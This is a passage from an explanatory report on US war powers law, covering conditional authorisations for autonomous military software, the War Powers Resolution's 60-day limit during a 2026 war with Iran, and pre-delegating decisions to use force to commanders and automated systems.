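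Deeks's worry about information applies to physical weapons with less adjustment. A legislature can easily overlook the software that proposes targets for an aircraft carrier's planes, even though it could hardly miss the carrier itself in the budget. An update may also change what the software does without any new spending. A bombing is easier to review than a cyber operation, because investigators can use wreckage, victims and witnesses to establish what the bomb hit. But finding out why the software listed the building as a target is just as hard.

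### Voting early, with conditions

Deeks proposes holding the vote earlier. Autonomous software has to be written before it can be used, which gives a legislature time to set conditions on its use. She suggests a statute that defines where the armed forces may use such software, against which adversaries and with what foreseeable effects, and that requires "hard stops on escalation". It could also require that the effects be reversible, or that the software find targets by itself but get a person's approval before attacking. Legislators who doubt their own expertise could appoint independent experts with security clearances to check that the armed forces comply.

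Section 1642 of the US defence act for 2019 already works partly this way. It lets Cyber Command respond proportionally once the president and the defence secretary find that Russia, China, North Korea or Iran is running a campaign of cyberattacks. Besides reporting within 48 hours, the secretary must include the operations in a quarterly report and describe the scale of the attacks to a wider group of committees once a year.

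If Cyber Command wanted software to act by itself under section 1642, officials could determine weeks in advance that a campaign exists, so that step would not slow the software down. But the software would still have to decide almost instantly whether a particular intrusion belonged to that campaign, and attackers commonly hide behind computers they have hijacked in other countries. Congress kept control by limiting the authority to four named states, and software has particular trouble identifying which state is behind an attack. Deeks concludes that the government would find it hard to rely on section 1642 unless the software responded only to attacks bearing the technical signatures of those states. Even that might fail, because a fifth state could imitate one of the four to provoke a fight between it and the United States. The software would also have to keep its response proportional,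 which means predicting the damage to a network it may know little about.

This limit would be looser for some physical attacks. Radar can often trace a ballistic missile to the country that launched it, but a small drone released from a lorry or a fishing boat may be no easier to trace than a cyberattack. A statute could therefore allow automatic fire against the launch sites of missiles from a named state and leave humans to decide how to respond to drones of unknown origin.

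Deeks thinks section 1642 may constrain a president less than its wording suggests, because the executive might rely on the president's own constitutional powers when the statute does not fit. She still considers legislation worthwhile, because presidents often obey legal limits on using the armed forces even while disputing them. She also proposes sending the 48-hour reports to the intelligence and foreign affairs committees and extending them to sensitive operations against any state.

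### The cost of open-ended authorisations

The United States has long experience of Congress voting before force is used, much of it discouraging. An authorization for use of military force (AUMF) is a statute that permits the president to use force against a stated enemy. According to Ramsey and Waxman, the country has fought every major war of the past sixty years under an AUMF. In each case, Congress left the president to decide whether to fight.

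By Ramsey and Waxman's count, before the Cold War Congress recognised a state of war seven times and left the decision to use force to the president only five times, usually in narrow terms. An 1839 statute, for instance, concerned the defence of disputed territory on the Maine border. Several of these powers went unused because the events that would have triggered them never happened. Broad authorisations began in the 1950s, when both Congress and the president believed that the Cold War called for quick responses anywhere in the world.

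The 2001 Authorization for Use of Military Force (AUMF) is arguably the broadest that the US Congress has passed. It lets the president use force against whoever "he determines" planned or aided the attacks of 11 September, or sheltered those who did. It names no enemy and sets no end date. Later presidents used it in countries far from Afghanistan and against groups such as the Islamic State, whose links to the attacks were tenuous. The 2002 authorisation for the war in Iraq remained in force for many years after Saddam Hussein's government fell, and in 2020 the White House cited it to justify killing the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani.

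An open-ended statute also spares legislators a hard decision. In 1991 the Senate voted by only 52 to 47 to give President George H. W. Bush the option of war with Iraq. Ramsey and Waxman doubt that it would have voted for war outright, or think it might have done so only after more diplomacy. They also wonder whether Congress would have examined the intelligence on Iraqi weapons more closely in 2002 if the decision had been its own. They admit that this is speculation. Their history also includes arguments for delegation. Presidents might bypass Congress more often if it could only say yes or no. An early vote can also work as a signal. President Eisenhower wanted authority in advance in 1955 because he thought it would deter China from attacking Taiwan.

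Deeks's proposal is closer to the 1839 statute than to the 2001 one, because it would name adversaries and limit effects. Her list of conditions has no expiry date, but the fate of the 2002 authorisation is a good reason to add one. Legislators would then have to review software that may have changed since they approved it.

Narrow conditions for advance approval are hardest to write for the wars in which speed matters most. In 1979 the Senate Foreign Relations Committee doubted that Congress could constitutionally authorise a president in advance to decide when US forces would fight for Taiwan. Some members of Congress have since proposed a law that would give the president that authority. If delay is as harmful as the war games suggest, such a law could save lives at the start of a war. It would also leave one person to decide, perhaps years after the vote, whether to fight a nuclear-armed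 state.

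## The 60-day limit in the War Powers Resolution and the 2026 war with Iran

Some presidents start a war without asking Congress. Congress passed the War Powers Resolution for those cases in 1973, in response to the Vietnam War and over President Nixon's veto. Under it, a president can still begin the fighting but must stop after 60 days unless Congress has approved it.

### What a president must do, and by when

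Under the War Powers Resolution, presidents should consult Congress, where they can, before sending forces into hostilities. They must report to Congress within 48 hours of doing so and update it at least every six months. They must also report sending combat-equipped forces into another country or substantially adding to forces already there, but only actual or imminent hostilities start the 60-day limit. Anderson (2026) explains in *Law and the Iran War, After the First 60 Days* that some administrations left it unclear which kind of report they were making so that they could later deny that the limit had started.

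The 60 days run from the day the president reports or the day the report was due, whichever comes first. A president who takes the full 48 hours to report therefore has 62 days from the start of hostilities. A president can add up to 30 days, but only by certifying that the troops' safety requires it while they withdraw.

The limit takes effect without any action by Congress. Legislators often avoid voting on wars, and under this rule a war is supposed to end if they do not vote to authorise it.

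The Senate's bill would have allowed 30 days and the House's 120, and negotiators compromised on 60, with a possible 30 more. The limit seems to reflect how much freedom each chamber was willing to leave a president, not an estimate of how long a war takes.

### What the Supreme Court's Chadha ruling changed

The 1973 law also gave Congress a way to end a war at any time. Under section 5(c), the president must withdraw forces if both houses direct it in a concurrent resolution, which does not go to the president for signature or veto. In *INS v. Chadha*, a 1983 immigration case, the Supreme Court held that Congress can impose new legal obligations only by passing a measure through both houses and presenting it to the president. No court has ruled on section 5(c) itself. According to *What Congressional Resolutions Mean for the War in Iran* (Anderson 2026), most lawyers think section 5(c)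 fails the same test, though a few scholars think the ruling does not cover it. Demand Progress, an advocacy group that opposes the Iran war, argues that section 5(c) still binds the president.

Congress can still end a war by joint resolution, which has the force of law, but the president can veto it. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, so 34 senators are enough to keep a war going. Just Security's *What the Iran War Reveals About the War Powers Resolution* (2026) points out that this reverses the Constitution's design, under which a president was supposed to need a majority in Congress to start a war.

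After Chadha, the Senate adopted a fast-track procedure that lets a simple majority bring a joint resolution to the floor. The House has no such procedure for joint resolutions, so members who want to force a vote there have to use a concurrent resolution. The timetable for a concurrent resolution gives a committee 15 days and the full chamber three more, and then gives the other chamber the same. A concurrent resolution introduced on the first day of a war could therefore take 36 days to pass both houses even if they met every deadline, while the main US bombing campaign against Iran in 2026 lasted 38 days.

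### How administrations narrowed "hostilities"

The limit applies only to "hostilities", which the Resolution does not define. The House Foreign Affairs Committee wrote in its 1973 report that it preferred "hostilities" to "armed conflict" because "hostilities" was broader. The committee meant the word to cover a confrontation in which nobody had fired yet but there was a clear and present danger of armed conflict.

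In 1975 the State Department's legal adviser gave Congress a much narrower definition, under which hostilities meant US units "actively engaged in exchanges of fire with opposing units of hostile forces". Just Security prefers the committee's reading because it came from legislators who passed the law, while the adviser spoke for an executive branch that had tried to block it with a veto. But the committee's definition appears only in its report, and Just Security concedes that Congress would have been on much firmer ground had it put the definition in the law.

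Administrations have since used the narrower reading in two ways. The first is to treat a single conflict as a series of separate incidents, each with its own 60 days. During the Tanker War of 1987–88, US and Iranian forces clashed repeatedly in the Persian Gulf over at least ten months. The Reagan administration reported each clash separately and sometimes added that it considered the matter closed. The United States nevertheless argued before the International Court of Justice that judges should weigh its response against the whole pattern of Iranian attacks. President Obama reported early strikes on the Islamic State separately in 2014, and President Biden did the same with strikes on Iran-backed militias in 2023 and 2024.

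This method suits short operations. An administration can present a strike that ends overnight as a closed incident, which it could hardly do with an army in the field. If faster targeting lets a force finish more of its operations in a night or two, the method will suit more of them.

The other way is to argue that an operation is too limited to count. In 2011, when the 60 days ran out on the bombing of Libya, Obama's administration told Congress that the operation no longer amounted to hostilities, although it had first reported it as such. It gave four reasons:

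- US forces mostly supported their NATO allies.
- They faced little danger, because there were no US ground troops and Libya could not threaten the aircraft.
- The fighting was unlikely to escalate.
- The means were limited, with airstrikes confined to air defences and a few drone strikes on other targets.

The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which had approved the start of the bombing, disagreed with this reading of the Resolution. So did the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, which approved legislation stating that the operations, including the drone strikes, were hostilities.

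The second Trump administration took the argument further in 2025. On 2 September it began bombing boats in the Caribbean and eastern Pacific that it accused of carrying drugs, and it reported the first strike to Congress. By November the 60 days were up, but the strikes continued. A senior official then told the Washington Post that the Resolution concerned putting US service members in harm's way. He said that drones launched from distant ships carried out most of the strikes, so the boats' crews could not endanger any Americans. Just Security replies that the same kind of strike in the same region had counted as hostilities in September.

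On the official's reading, a campaign fought entirely with remote weapons, in which only the other side is at risk, would never reach the 60-day limit, no matter how long it lasted or how many people it killed. This is a larger threat to the Resolution than speed, because a fast campaign, such as one that takes 38 days, still has to end within 60 days to avoid the limit.

### From the first strikes to 1 May

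The administration could not easily use that argument about Iran, which struck back at US bases across the region. By early May, 13 US service members had died and hundreds had been injured. The administration instead used the argument about separate incidents.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Trump sent Congress a report "consistent with the War Powers Resolution" on 2 March (ABC News, 2026), so the 60-day limit ended on 1 May. The first resolutions to stop the war failed in the Senate on 4 March and in the House the next day (Bomboy, 2026, *Does the War Powers Resolution debate take on a new context*).

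Trump ordered a ceasefire on 7 April, 38 days after the first strikes and 24 days before the 60-day limit that Congress set in 1973 was due to expire. Even if he had fully complied with the Resolution, he would not have needed a vote in Congress to strike any of the roughly 13,000 targets that US forces had hit by then. Faster targeting with AI may have helped shorten the air war, though nobody outside the Pentagon can say by how much.

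Congress had time to act. Both chambers voted on the war in its first week, and majorities let it continue. The bombing went on for 33 days after the House vote. A concurrent resolution can take up to 36 days, but majorities that wanted to stop the war could have passed one sooner.

The war then continued at sea. On 13 April the US Navy began to blockade Iranian ports. On 19 April a destroyer disabled an Iranian-flagged ship with gunfire, and Marines came down from helicopters to seize it. On 30 April Defense Secretary Hegseth told senators that, as he understood it, the 60-day clock "pauses or stops in a cease-fire", according to Defense One's *Why the War Powers Resolution deadline doesn’t actually constrain presidents* (2026). On 1 May, the day of the deadline, Trump wrote to Congress that there had been no exchange of fire with Iran since 7 April and that the hostilities "have terminated".

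Trump had used 36 of his 60 days when the ceasefire began. If the ceasefire only paused the clock, he had 24 days left for any renewed fighting. If it ended the hostilities, he got a new 60 days whenever they resumed. Under the second reading, a president could bomb for 38 days, stop for a week and bomb for another 38 without needing a vote in Congress.

### Whether the ceasefire ended the hostilities

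The administration had precedents for its argument, since Reagan, Obama and Biden had all treated fighting as a series of incidents. Trump had also called the Resolution unconstitutional, but his letter did not rely on that claim. The executive branch's own Office of Legal Counsel had undercut it in 1980 by accepting that Congress may set a 60-day limit.

Just Security objects that the administration was still using force. A blockade is an act of war, and the Supreme Court treated Lincoln's blockade of the southern ports as conclusive evidence that a war existed. On the day of his letter, Trump told an audience in Florida, "We're in a war." Just Security also disputes the claim that nobody had exchanged fire, citing the ship disabled on 19 April. The administration could plausibly reply that shooting at a merchant ship is not an exchange of fire with an opposing military unit.

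Anderson's objection is harder to answer because it holds even under the executive branch's own definitions. The limit covers imminent hostilities as well as actual ones, and the legal adviser's 1975 letter defined imminent hostilities as a serious risk from hostile fire to US forces. US sailors enforcing a blockade off Iran faced that risk every day. Trump kept threatening to resume the bombing, and according to CBS News' *House Republicans pull vote on Iran war resolution* (2026), he claimed in May to have been an hour away from ordering another strike. In the earlier cases, administrations could at least argue that they expected no further fighting.

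On 4 May the Navy began Project Freedom, an operation to protect commercial ships in the Strait of Hormuz, and soon exchanged fire with Iranian forces. Hegseth called it "separate and distinct" from the earlier campaign, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio described it as defensive, saying US forces would shoot only if Iran shot first. Earlier administrations had argued that forces who defend themselves on a lawful mission have not been "introduced" into hostilities, so the 60-day period does not start. That argument seems weak when the mission sends forces through a strait where Iran is already attacking ships. Trump suspended the operation on 6 May at the request of diplomats trying to negotiate peace.

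Presidents who treat a conflict as a series of separate incidents have normally sent Congress a new report after each one. Anderson found no public report on the blockade, the seizure of the ship or Project Freedom. This suggests that the administration did not want to say whether these actions were part of the old hostilities or new ones.

### The fighting resumes

US and Iranian forces exchanged strikes three times in one week in June, according to BreakingNews.ie's *US and Iran exchange new strikes*. In one round, Iran fired at Bahrain, Kuwait and Jordan (WPLG, *US launches new strikes on Iran, which fires back at Gulf states*, 2026). Later that month the two governments signed an interim deal, and Trump lifted the blockade. On 11 July, *Trump says US, Iran agree to continue talks but ceasefire over* (Holland and Alashray, 2026) reported that Trump had declared the ceasefire over. Three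 days later he ordered a new blockade and more strikes (AsiaOne, *Trump resumes Iran port blockade and threatens strikes on energy targets*, 2026). *US, Iran ceasefire unravels* (Gambrell, 2026) described US strikes on dozens of targets overnight, followed by more in daylight.

Finucane and Bridgeman, two lawyers who had criticised the 1 May letter, judged in *How Congress Can End Trump's Iran War and Prevent the Next One* (2026) that the administration seemed to be treating the July strikes as new hostilities with their own 60-day clock. Counting from 14 July, with two days to report, that clock would have run out on 14 September. The blockade was still in force in December, and Congress had not authorised it. Even if the July strikes began new hostilities, the administration would need another pause and restart to stay within the limit.

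### Twenty-one votes

Congress kept voting on the war throughout this period. Outlook India's *Senate Blocks Iran War Powers Resolution 51-48* counts 21 votes in the two chambers up to 19 November, and the table lists the main ones.

| Date in 2026 | Days since the first strikes | Chamber | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March | 4 | Senate | Rejected a resolution, 47–53 |
| 16 April | 47 | House | Rejected a resolution, 213–214 |
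| 19 May | 80 | Senate | Moved a joint resolution out of committee, 50–47 |
| 3 June | 95 | House | Passed a concurrent resolution, 215–208 |
| 23 June | 115 | Senate | Passed the same resolution, 50–48 |
| 23 July | 145 | House | Passed a second resolution, 214–208 |
| 15 September | 199 | House | Passed a third resolution, 220–204 |
| 24 September | 208 | Senate | Rejected a House-passed resolution, 49–50 |
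| 19 November | 264 | Senate | Rejected the House's September resolution, 48–51 |

Although the president ignored the 60-day limit, it influenced some of these votes. Before the narrow defeat in April, some Republicans had indicated that they might switch if the war went past 1 May, according to CBS News' *Latest effort to rein in Trump on Iran falls short*. In mid-May the House tied 212–212. On 21 May Republican leaders cancelled a vote they expected to lose, and Brian Fitzpatrick, a Pennsylvania Republican, explained his support for the resolution by saying "We're past 60 days". Anderson gives other reasons why legislators changed sides. The war was growing more unpopular, and Trump had helped challengers defeat several Republican legislators in primaries, which left those members with little to lose.

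*US Senate joins House in voting to halt Iran war* (Zengerle, 2026) reported that on 23 June, for the first time since 1973, both houses had passed a resolution directing a president to remove forces from hostilities. A White House official dismissed the vote, saying that the resolution had no legal force because it did not go to the president, that it had passed only because two Republicans were absent, and that the hostilities had ended on 7 April. Trump called it "poorly timed and meaningless".

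U.S. House of Representatives' *H. Con. Res. 86* (2026) exempts forces needed to defend the United States or its partners from imminent attack, provided the president respects the 60-day limit in using them. This gave Trump another possible argument for continuing the war, since he has described all of it as defensive.

Anderson thinks the June resolution may still matter in law. Government lawyers justify unilateral strikes partly by the long history of presidents using force while Congress acquiesced. A resolution passed by both houses is good evidence that Congress did not acquiesce this time. Judges have also suggested they might hear a war powers case if Congress and the president clearly disagreed. These effects are indirect, and neither stops a bombing campaign already under way.

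Senate support then fell. Trump confronted Republican senators over lunch the day after the June vote, and enough of them changed their votes to block the joint resolution that the Senate had advanced in May. Murray's *Senate GOP tanks new resolution blocking Trump’s war in Iran* follows two of the Republicans involved. Bill Cassidy of Louisiana voted for the June resolution and against the next two. Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted for the September resolution and against the November one, though his vote alone would not have passed either. In CBS News' *Iran war powers measure again falls short in Senate*, Tillis said that the resolution did not go to the president, "so it's just a statement from Congress. I've made that statement." His answer shows how Chadha weakened the procedure even among senators who opposed Trump's handling of the war, because they have less reason to repeat a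 vote that has no legal effect.

Lack of time explains none of this. By 5 December the conflict had lasted 280 days, more than four times the limit. Congress had several months to pass a measure and did so once, but the president carried on.

### The lawsuits

Some in Congress wanted the courts to enforce the June resolution. On 23 July Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, filed a measure that would require the Speaker, Mike Johnson, to sue, according to Common Dreams' *As Trump Ignores War Powers Votes, Groups Urge Congress to Sue*. Johnson, a Republican, had worked to keep war powers resolutions off the floor.

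Anderson explains why such suits usually fail. Judges have often refused to decide war powers disputes because they see them as political. This has been less of an obstacle since 2012, when the Supreme Court held in *Zivotofsky v. Clinton* that judges must decide whether a president has broken a statute, even in foreign affairs. Plaintiffs must still show that the violation injured them in particular, and individual legislators generally cannot. A majority of a chamber might be able to, by arguing that it would have voted against the war if Trump had asked for approval. Service members affected by the operations might be able to show injury more easily, since courts heard such cases during the Vietnam War.

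The suit that went ahead was brought by NIAC Action, an Iranian-American advocacy group, which sued Trump in a federal court in Washington on 24 September, the day of the Senate's 49–50 vote. Scripps News' *Iranian-American group sues Trump, claiming Iran war is unconstitutional without Congressional approval* reports that the group based its claim of injury on harm to members' relatives in Iran and asked the judge to declare the war unlawful, without initially asking for an order to stop it. Eight Iranian civilians who had lost family members joined the case in November. On 4 December the lawyers asked for a quick ruling without a trial, according to Common Dreams' *In ‘Pioneering’ Case, Iran War Victims Ask Court to Declare Trump Assault*. The plaintiffs rely on the Constitution's clause on declaring war, so the judge could rule for them without settling the meaning of "hostilities".

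### The elections and the fight over money

Republicans lost both chambers in the elections of 3 November. Israel National News' *Senate rejects bid to restrict Trump's Iran strikes* reported that, of the five House Republicans who had supported the September resolution against the war and ran again, four lost. It also reported that Trump had considered new strikes since the election but had largely held back from another major offensive. The election result may have restrained him, though he says the blockade is doing enough damage by itself.

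Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats from January and a projected 258 in the House. They will be four votes short of the 60 needed to end a filibuster, and 11 senators and 32 representatives short of overriding a veto. Anderson (2026) concludes in *Congress's Options for Ending the Iran War* that they will have to attach any limits on the war to legislation that Trump wants.

Democrats began trying to restrict the war through government funding before the new Congress met. Funding was due to run out on 11 December, and Republicans needed Democratic votes to extend it. Senators Tammy Duckworth, Tim Kaine and Jeff Merkley drafted a ban on spending for offensive operations against Iran unless Congress authorised them. In return, they offered to pay to replace some of the munitions used in the war. *Dems Prepare Government Funding Plan That Restricts Iran War* (Rainey, 2026) quotes John Thune,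 the Republican leader in the Senate, as hoping for an agreement.

As of 5 December there was no deal, and the blockade was the main obstacle. Duckworth and Kaine consider it offensive and want the ban to cover it. Thune said the wording "creates a lot of heartburn", according to Republic World's *Democrats See New Leverage to Restrict Trump's War in Iran*. Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, called any agreement a "fiction", since Trump has described the war as defensive from the start. As in 1973, the drafters had made their limit depend on a word that the president's lawyers would interpret. They also added a rule that the administration must notify Congress within three days of any defensive operation, which would at least show what it was counting as defence.

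Congress's control of funding may also constrain the president less than it appears to. Peter Welch, a Democratic senator, conceded that the president has "an immense amount of latitude" to move funds. CBS News' *Live Updates* of 1 December reported that Trump thought the United States would be "okay" if Congress refused to pay for more of the war. By 4 December the blockade had turned back 163 vessels, according to that day's *Live Updates*, and Iran's security chief was refusing to reopen the Strait of Hormuz until the United States met all seven of his government's conditions.

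### Proposals to repair the Resolution

Members of both parties have introduced bills to rewrite the War Powers Resolution. Just Security recommends that any reform define "hostilities", substantially shorten the 60-day deadline, and cut off funding automatically once the deadline passes.

Defining "hostilities" would have the clearest effect where administrations denied that any were taking place. If Congress wrote that launching strikes counts as hostilities whether or not anyone can shoot back, the arguments about Libya and the boats would fail. To settle the Iran dispute, the definition would also have to cover blockades and specify how long a ceasefire must last before a new clock can start. Lawyers would look for gaps in the new wording, but they would have less freedom than they do with an undefined word.

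With an automatic cutoff, Congress would not have to pass a new law over a veto every time a president ignored the deadline. Spending money without an appropriation is also a clearer breach of the law than relying on a disputed reading of "hostilities", so officials might be more reluctant to risk it. Welch's doubt would also apply here, unless the cutoff stopped the Pentagon from shifting money between accounts.

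Shortening the deadline would only partly solve the problem of speed. A limit of 20 days, for example, would have expired on 22 March, 16 days before the bombing ended. But at the campaign's average rate of about 340 targets a day, US forces would already have struck some 7,500 of the 13,000. A shorter limit might also encourage commanders to do as much as possible before it ran out, and targeting software makes that easier. No deadline that starts after an operation begins could have constrained the January raid on Venezuela, which was over almost as soon as Trump had to report it.

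Congress would probably have to pass any of these changes over a veto, so Just Security considers them unlikely while Trump is in office. Until he leaves, it expects Congress's power to withhold funding to be more useful.

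## Delegating the decision in advance to commanders and machines

Congress spent nine months voting on the war with Iran, but a missile that will land in ten minutes leaves no time to consult Congress and may leave none to consult the president. Governments prepare for such attacks by pre-delegation, which means authorising an officer or a machine in advance to respond. The practice is much older than AI. The United States used it for nuclear weapons in the 1950s, and the US Navy later built it into the defences of its warships.

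### The president's ten minutes

A missile launched from Russia takes about half an hour to reach the United States, and one launched from a submarine near the coast could arrive in less than half that time. Warning crews have to detect the launch, check it against other sensors and brief the president, and the crews who would fire back need a few minutes at the end. By most estimates that leaves the president ten minutes or less to decide. Congress could not assemble in that time, so a response would rest on the president's constitutional power to repel sudden attacks.

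The international security scholars Erskine and Miller point out in *Computer says, “war”* (2026) that the president alone has authority to order the use of nuclear weapons. Officers must refuse a clearly unlawful order, but no adviser or legislator can veto a lawful one.

Lack of time only partly explains this authority, because it also covers striking first. A president who wanted to use nuclear weapons in a conventional war might have days or weeks to ask Congress. Representative Ted Lieu and Senator Ed Markey have repeatedly proposed a bill, which Congress has not passed, that would forbid a nuclear first strike unless Congress had declared war. They argue that the Constitution gives Congress the decision to start a nuclear war. Opponents reply that the commander-in-chief must be free to choose weapons once a war has begun, and that adversaries would fear the United States less if they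 knew a president needed a vote.

The ten-minute limit also depends on policy. A president has to decide that quickly only if the plan is to launch land-based missiles before incoming warheads destroy them in their silos. Missile submarines hidden at sea would probably survive and could fire back hours or days later, so a government that trusts its submarines can wait until it is sure the attack is real.

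AI could strengthen or weaken that trust. Erskine and Miller warn that better ocean sensing could make submarines easier to hunt, and that constant surveillance could expose mobile missiles on land. They do not expect AI to make a disarming strike possible in the foreseeable future, but leaders who doubt that their forces would survive may still want to fire sooner. Erskine (2025), in *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making*, summarises the political scientist Benjamin Zala's more hopeful point that pattern recognition could also help a state confirm that its forces would survive an attack and calculate how they should evade one.

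### Eisenhower's seven officials

If only the president can order a nuclear launch, no one can order one when the president is dead or out of reach. President Eisenhower therefore authorised seven military officials to launch nuclear weapons in emergencies when an attack left no time, or no means, to ask the president. *(Sub)Delegating National Security Powers* (Deeks, 2024) cites this as an example of a high-stakes delegation. Delegating in advance can discourage an enemy from destroying Washington to prevent retaliation, but only if the enemy knows about it, and Eisenhower kept his delegation secret.

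A commander might use the authority when the president would not have. In January 1961 McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, warned the newly inaugurated President Kennedy that a commander facing a large Soviet attack could start a nuclear war if he could not reach the White House. Something as ordinary as a broken cable could cut off contact, leaving the commander to judge alone whether the president's conditions applied.

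Lawyers still dispute whether a president may delegate this decision, and judges have given little guidance. Supporters argue that a commander-in-chief has always had to act through officers, and that a power to repel attacks would mean little if it ended with the president's death. A law from the early 1950s also lets presidents assign their legal functions to department heads and other Senate-confirmed officials, including senior officers. Opponents argue that the framers made an exception to Congress's power for one elected person, which does not easily extend to an unelected officer. The law from the 1950s also may not cover a power that comes from the Constitution.

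### What delegation costs and who finds out about it

Presidents delegate many less drastic powers. Deeks notes in UVA Law's *Using Artificial Intelligence in Warfare Creates Constitutional Concerns, Argues Professor* that recent presidents have let the military launch offensive cyber operations without asking them first. According to *The Insidious War Powers Status Quo*, a Yale Law Journal reply to Waxman, Trump delegated more power to lower-level officials and military officers during his first term.

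Deeks identifies several drawbacks of delegation. Voters find it harder to know whom to blame for a decision. The official who receives the power may not use it as the president intended, and generally knows less about the other foreign policy concerns that bear on the decision. For example, a regional commander with excellent radar data might not know that diplomats are an hour away from a settlement. Delegating the power to someone below the defence secretary also shifts control over war from civilians to military officers.

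Congress can do little about delegations it doesn't know about, and Deeks's *(Sub)Delegating National Security Powers* finds that Congress, and even presidents, have gaps in their knowledge of existing ones. Presidents may not know about a delegation because a classified order can outlast whoever signed it. Kennedy, for example, learned of Eisenhower's delegation from Bundy. The paper also finds that some delegations departed from limits set by Congress, and that presidents have resisted seemingly reasonable limits on delegating decisions that could lead to armed conflict.

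She considers how far Congress may restrict secret delegations and whether it could at least require presidents to report them. A reporting requirement is easier to defend constitutionally because it leaves the choice with the president, although government lawyers could still object that it exposes war plans. The 48-hour reports on cyber operations are a partial precedent, but they cover operations under a power that Congress itself granted, whereas a list of standing delegations would identify who already has authority to start fighting.

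Deeks wants both Congress and the president to uncover delegations and organise them more consistently. One simple way would be for each delegation to lapse a few months after a new president takes office unless that president renews it. The new president would then have to learn about the delegation, though Congress would still find out only if told.

### Ships and missile batteries that fire by themselves

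American weapons have had autonomous functions for eight decades, according to CNAS (2021), a US defence think tank. In 1945 they included a radar-guided glide bomb that homed in on ships, though a person still chose the target.

Having a person approve each shot is often impractical for a ship under missile attack. A missile skimming the sea at just under the speed of sound might appear over the horizon 27 kilometres away, which leaves the crew about 90 seconds to respond. If several arrive together, approving each shot could use up most of that time. The US Navy's Aegis combat system therefore has an automatic setting in which the ship fires at incoming objects that meet conditions the captain has approved beforehand. The Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun for missiles that get past the other defences, can also find, track and shoot at them by itself. The Army's Patriot missile batteries have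 an automatic mode too.

In these modes, the captain pre-delegates the decision by approving, perhaps hours before an attack, a description of what the ship may shoot at, such as anything within a certain distance that approaches above a certain speed. The crew is on the loop and can stop the firing, but in 90 seconds they will probably have time to catch only an obvious mistake. Most of the human judgement therefore goes into writing the description and deciding when to use the mode, which a careful captain would keep off near an airline route.

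These modes have caused less controversy than other autonomous weapons, mainly because a missile has nobody inside it. They also stop once they have dealt with the incoming missile and do not attack whoever launched it.

### When programming a response amounts to a decision for war

In *Delegating War Initiation to Machines* (2024), Deeks argues that if a state lets an autonomous system initiate force, it may in effect have delegated the decision to go to war. States may come to think such systems necessary against hypersonic missiles and other forms of "hyperwar", fighting too fast for people to make the individual decisions in time.

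Hypersonic missiles fly at more than five times the speed of sound, covering 100 kilometres in about a minute. They have set off what the Arms Control Association's *Assessing the Dangers* (2023) calls an "arms race in speed". The warheads of long-range ballistic missiles already travel much faster, so the main novelty of hypersonic missiles is their flight path. They fly lower than ballistic missiles, so ground radar detects them later and defenders have less warning. They can also turn in flight, so defenders may not know the target until shortly before impact. This would most affect governments that are near the launch site or have aircraft and command posts within range.

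Shooting down such a missile automatically is not a decision to go to war, but Deeks gives two examples of automated responses that would be. A state could let its nuclear command system judge when to launch in response to what looks like an imminent attack. Or it could let a cyber system respond to an attack on a military base by setting off implants, hostile code the state had already hidden in the attacker's networks, to cause physical damage. In both cases leaders have decided to use force if certain conditions arise, and the machine decides whether they have arisen.

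How much of the decision leaders have delegated depends on those conditions. If the rule is to respond once a warhead has exploded on the state's territory, the machine only has to detect the explosion and identify who caused it. If the rule is to respond to an imminent attack, the machine has to judge what the adversary is about to do, which is usually what a president and a legislature would most want to debate. The size of the response also matters, because a state can apologise for jamming a radar for an hour after a false alarm but cannot undo a nuclear launch.

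Some of the drawbacks that Deeks attributes to delegation are smaller when the delegate is a machine. Software has no ambitions, and if civilians write its rules, power need not pass to officers. But software cannot take diplomatic talks into account unless someone supplies that information, and it is harder to identify who is responsible. It could be the president who approved the system, the officer who switched it on or the engineer who chose its thresholds.

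The 1950s law on delegation refers to officials, and software is not an official. The government's lawyers could reply that a president who uses such a system is choosing a weapon, not delegating. This argument is convincing for an interceptor, but it becomes less convincing the more the machine has to judge. Deeks advises states to settle such questions under their own laws before they introduce these systems, and urges Congress to legislate for strong oversight. The conditional statute she proposed for cyber operations would be one way to do this.

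### Systems that act and systems that advise

Much of the research on AI and the decision to fight comes from a project that Erskine led at the Australian National University from 2022 to 2025, with funding from Australia's Department of Defence. She and Miller of Harvard edited the project's two collections of articles. *AI and the Decision to Go to War* (Erskine and Miller, 2024) introduces the first collection, which includes the Deeks paper on machines. It distinguishes systems that act by themselves, mainly in automated self-defence, from decision-support systems that inform leaders.

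The main concern with systems that act is error. In a later article for the project, Deeks describes three ways in which an autonomous system might start a war by mistake. Its makers may have trained it badly, another state may have corrupted its data, or it may interact with an adversary's system in a way nobody intended. In one of her scenarios, involving autonomous underwater vehicles, the system cannot recognise a warning shot. A human captain would probably understand it as a signal to turn back.

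Systems that only advise leave a person formally in charge, but Erskine and Miller fear that leaders will defer to them, partly from automation bias, the tendency to accept machine output without adequate checking. In a nuclear crisis, a president might simply endorse a recommendation that nobody in the room could audit. The United States also has 18 intelligence organisations, and if each builds its own system, a president with ten minutes to decide may receive several confident assessments that disagree. The president could at least infer from the disagreement that the evidence was weak, but would have little time to find out why.

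The project's researchers disagree about whether machine advice makes decisions worse. Neil Renic argues that relying on it stops leaders from developing the moral and political judgement that decisions about war require. Karina Vold thinks it could improve strategic reasoning by narrowing the options and compensating for fatigue. Nicholas Wheeler and Marcus Holmes suggest that AI could help leaders in a nuclear crisis recognise that an adversary is acting out of fear, and that their own actions may have caused it. They examine the Cuban Missile Crisis and Able Archer, a 1983 NATO exercise that alarmed Soviet leaders. But they warn against letting data replace the personal contact through which leaders build trust.

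These are mostly arguments from theory, law and thought experiments. An exception is Paul Lushenko's experiment on what leads senior US officers to trust AI in strategic decisions, though it measured their attitudes and not how they would act in a crisis. Erskine and Miller accept that AI's role in decisions to go to war is still speculative, but they cite some evidence that AI is starting to play one, including reports that contractors working with US special forces tested software for predicting enemy attacks.

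Advisory systems are likely to matter sooner because they don't change who has authority, and they can influence slow decisions as easily as fast ones. Yet Erskine and Miller find that international talks on military AI have concentrated on weapons and rarely considered software that advises leaders on whether to fight. They see a small change in the document that 61 states supported after a summit in Seoul in September 2024, because it lists a lower threshold for conflict among the risks.

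### A rule made calmly against an order given in haste

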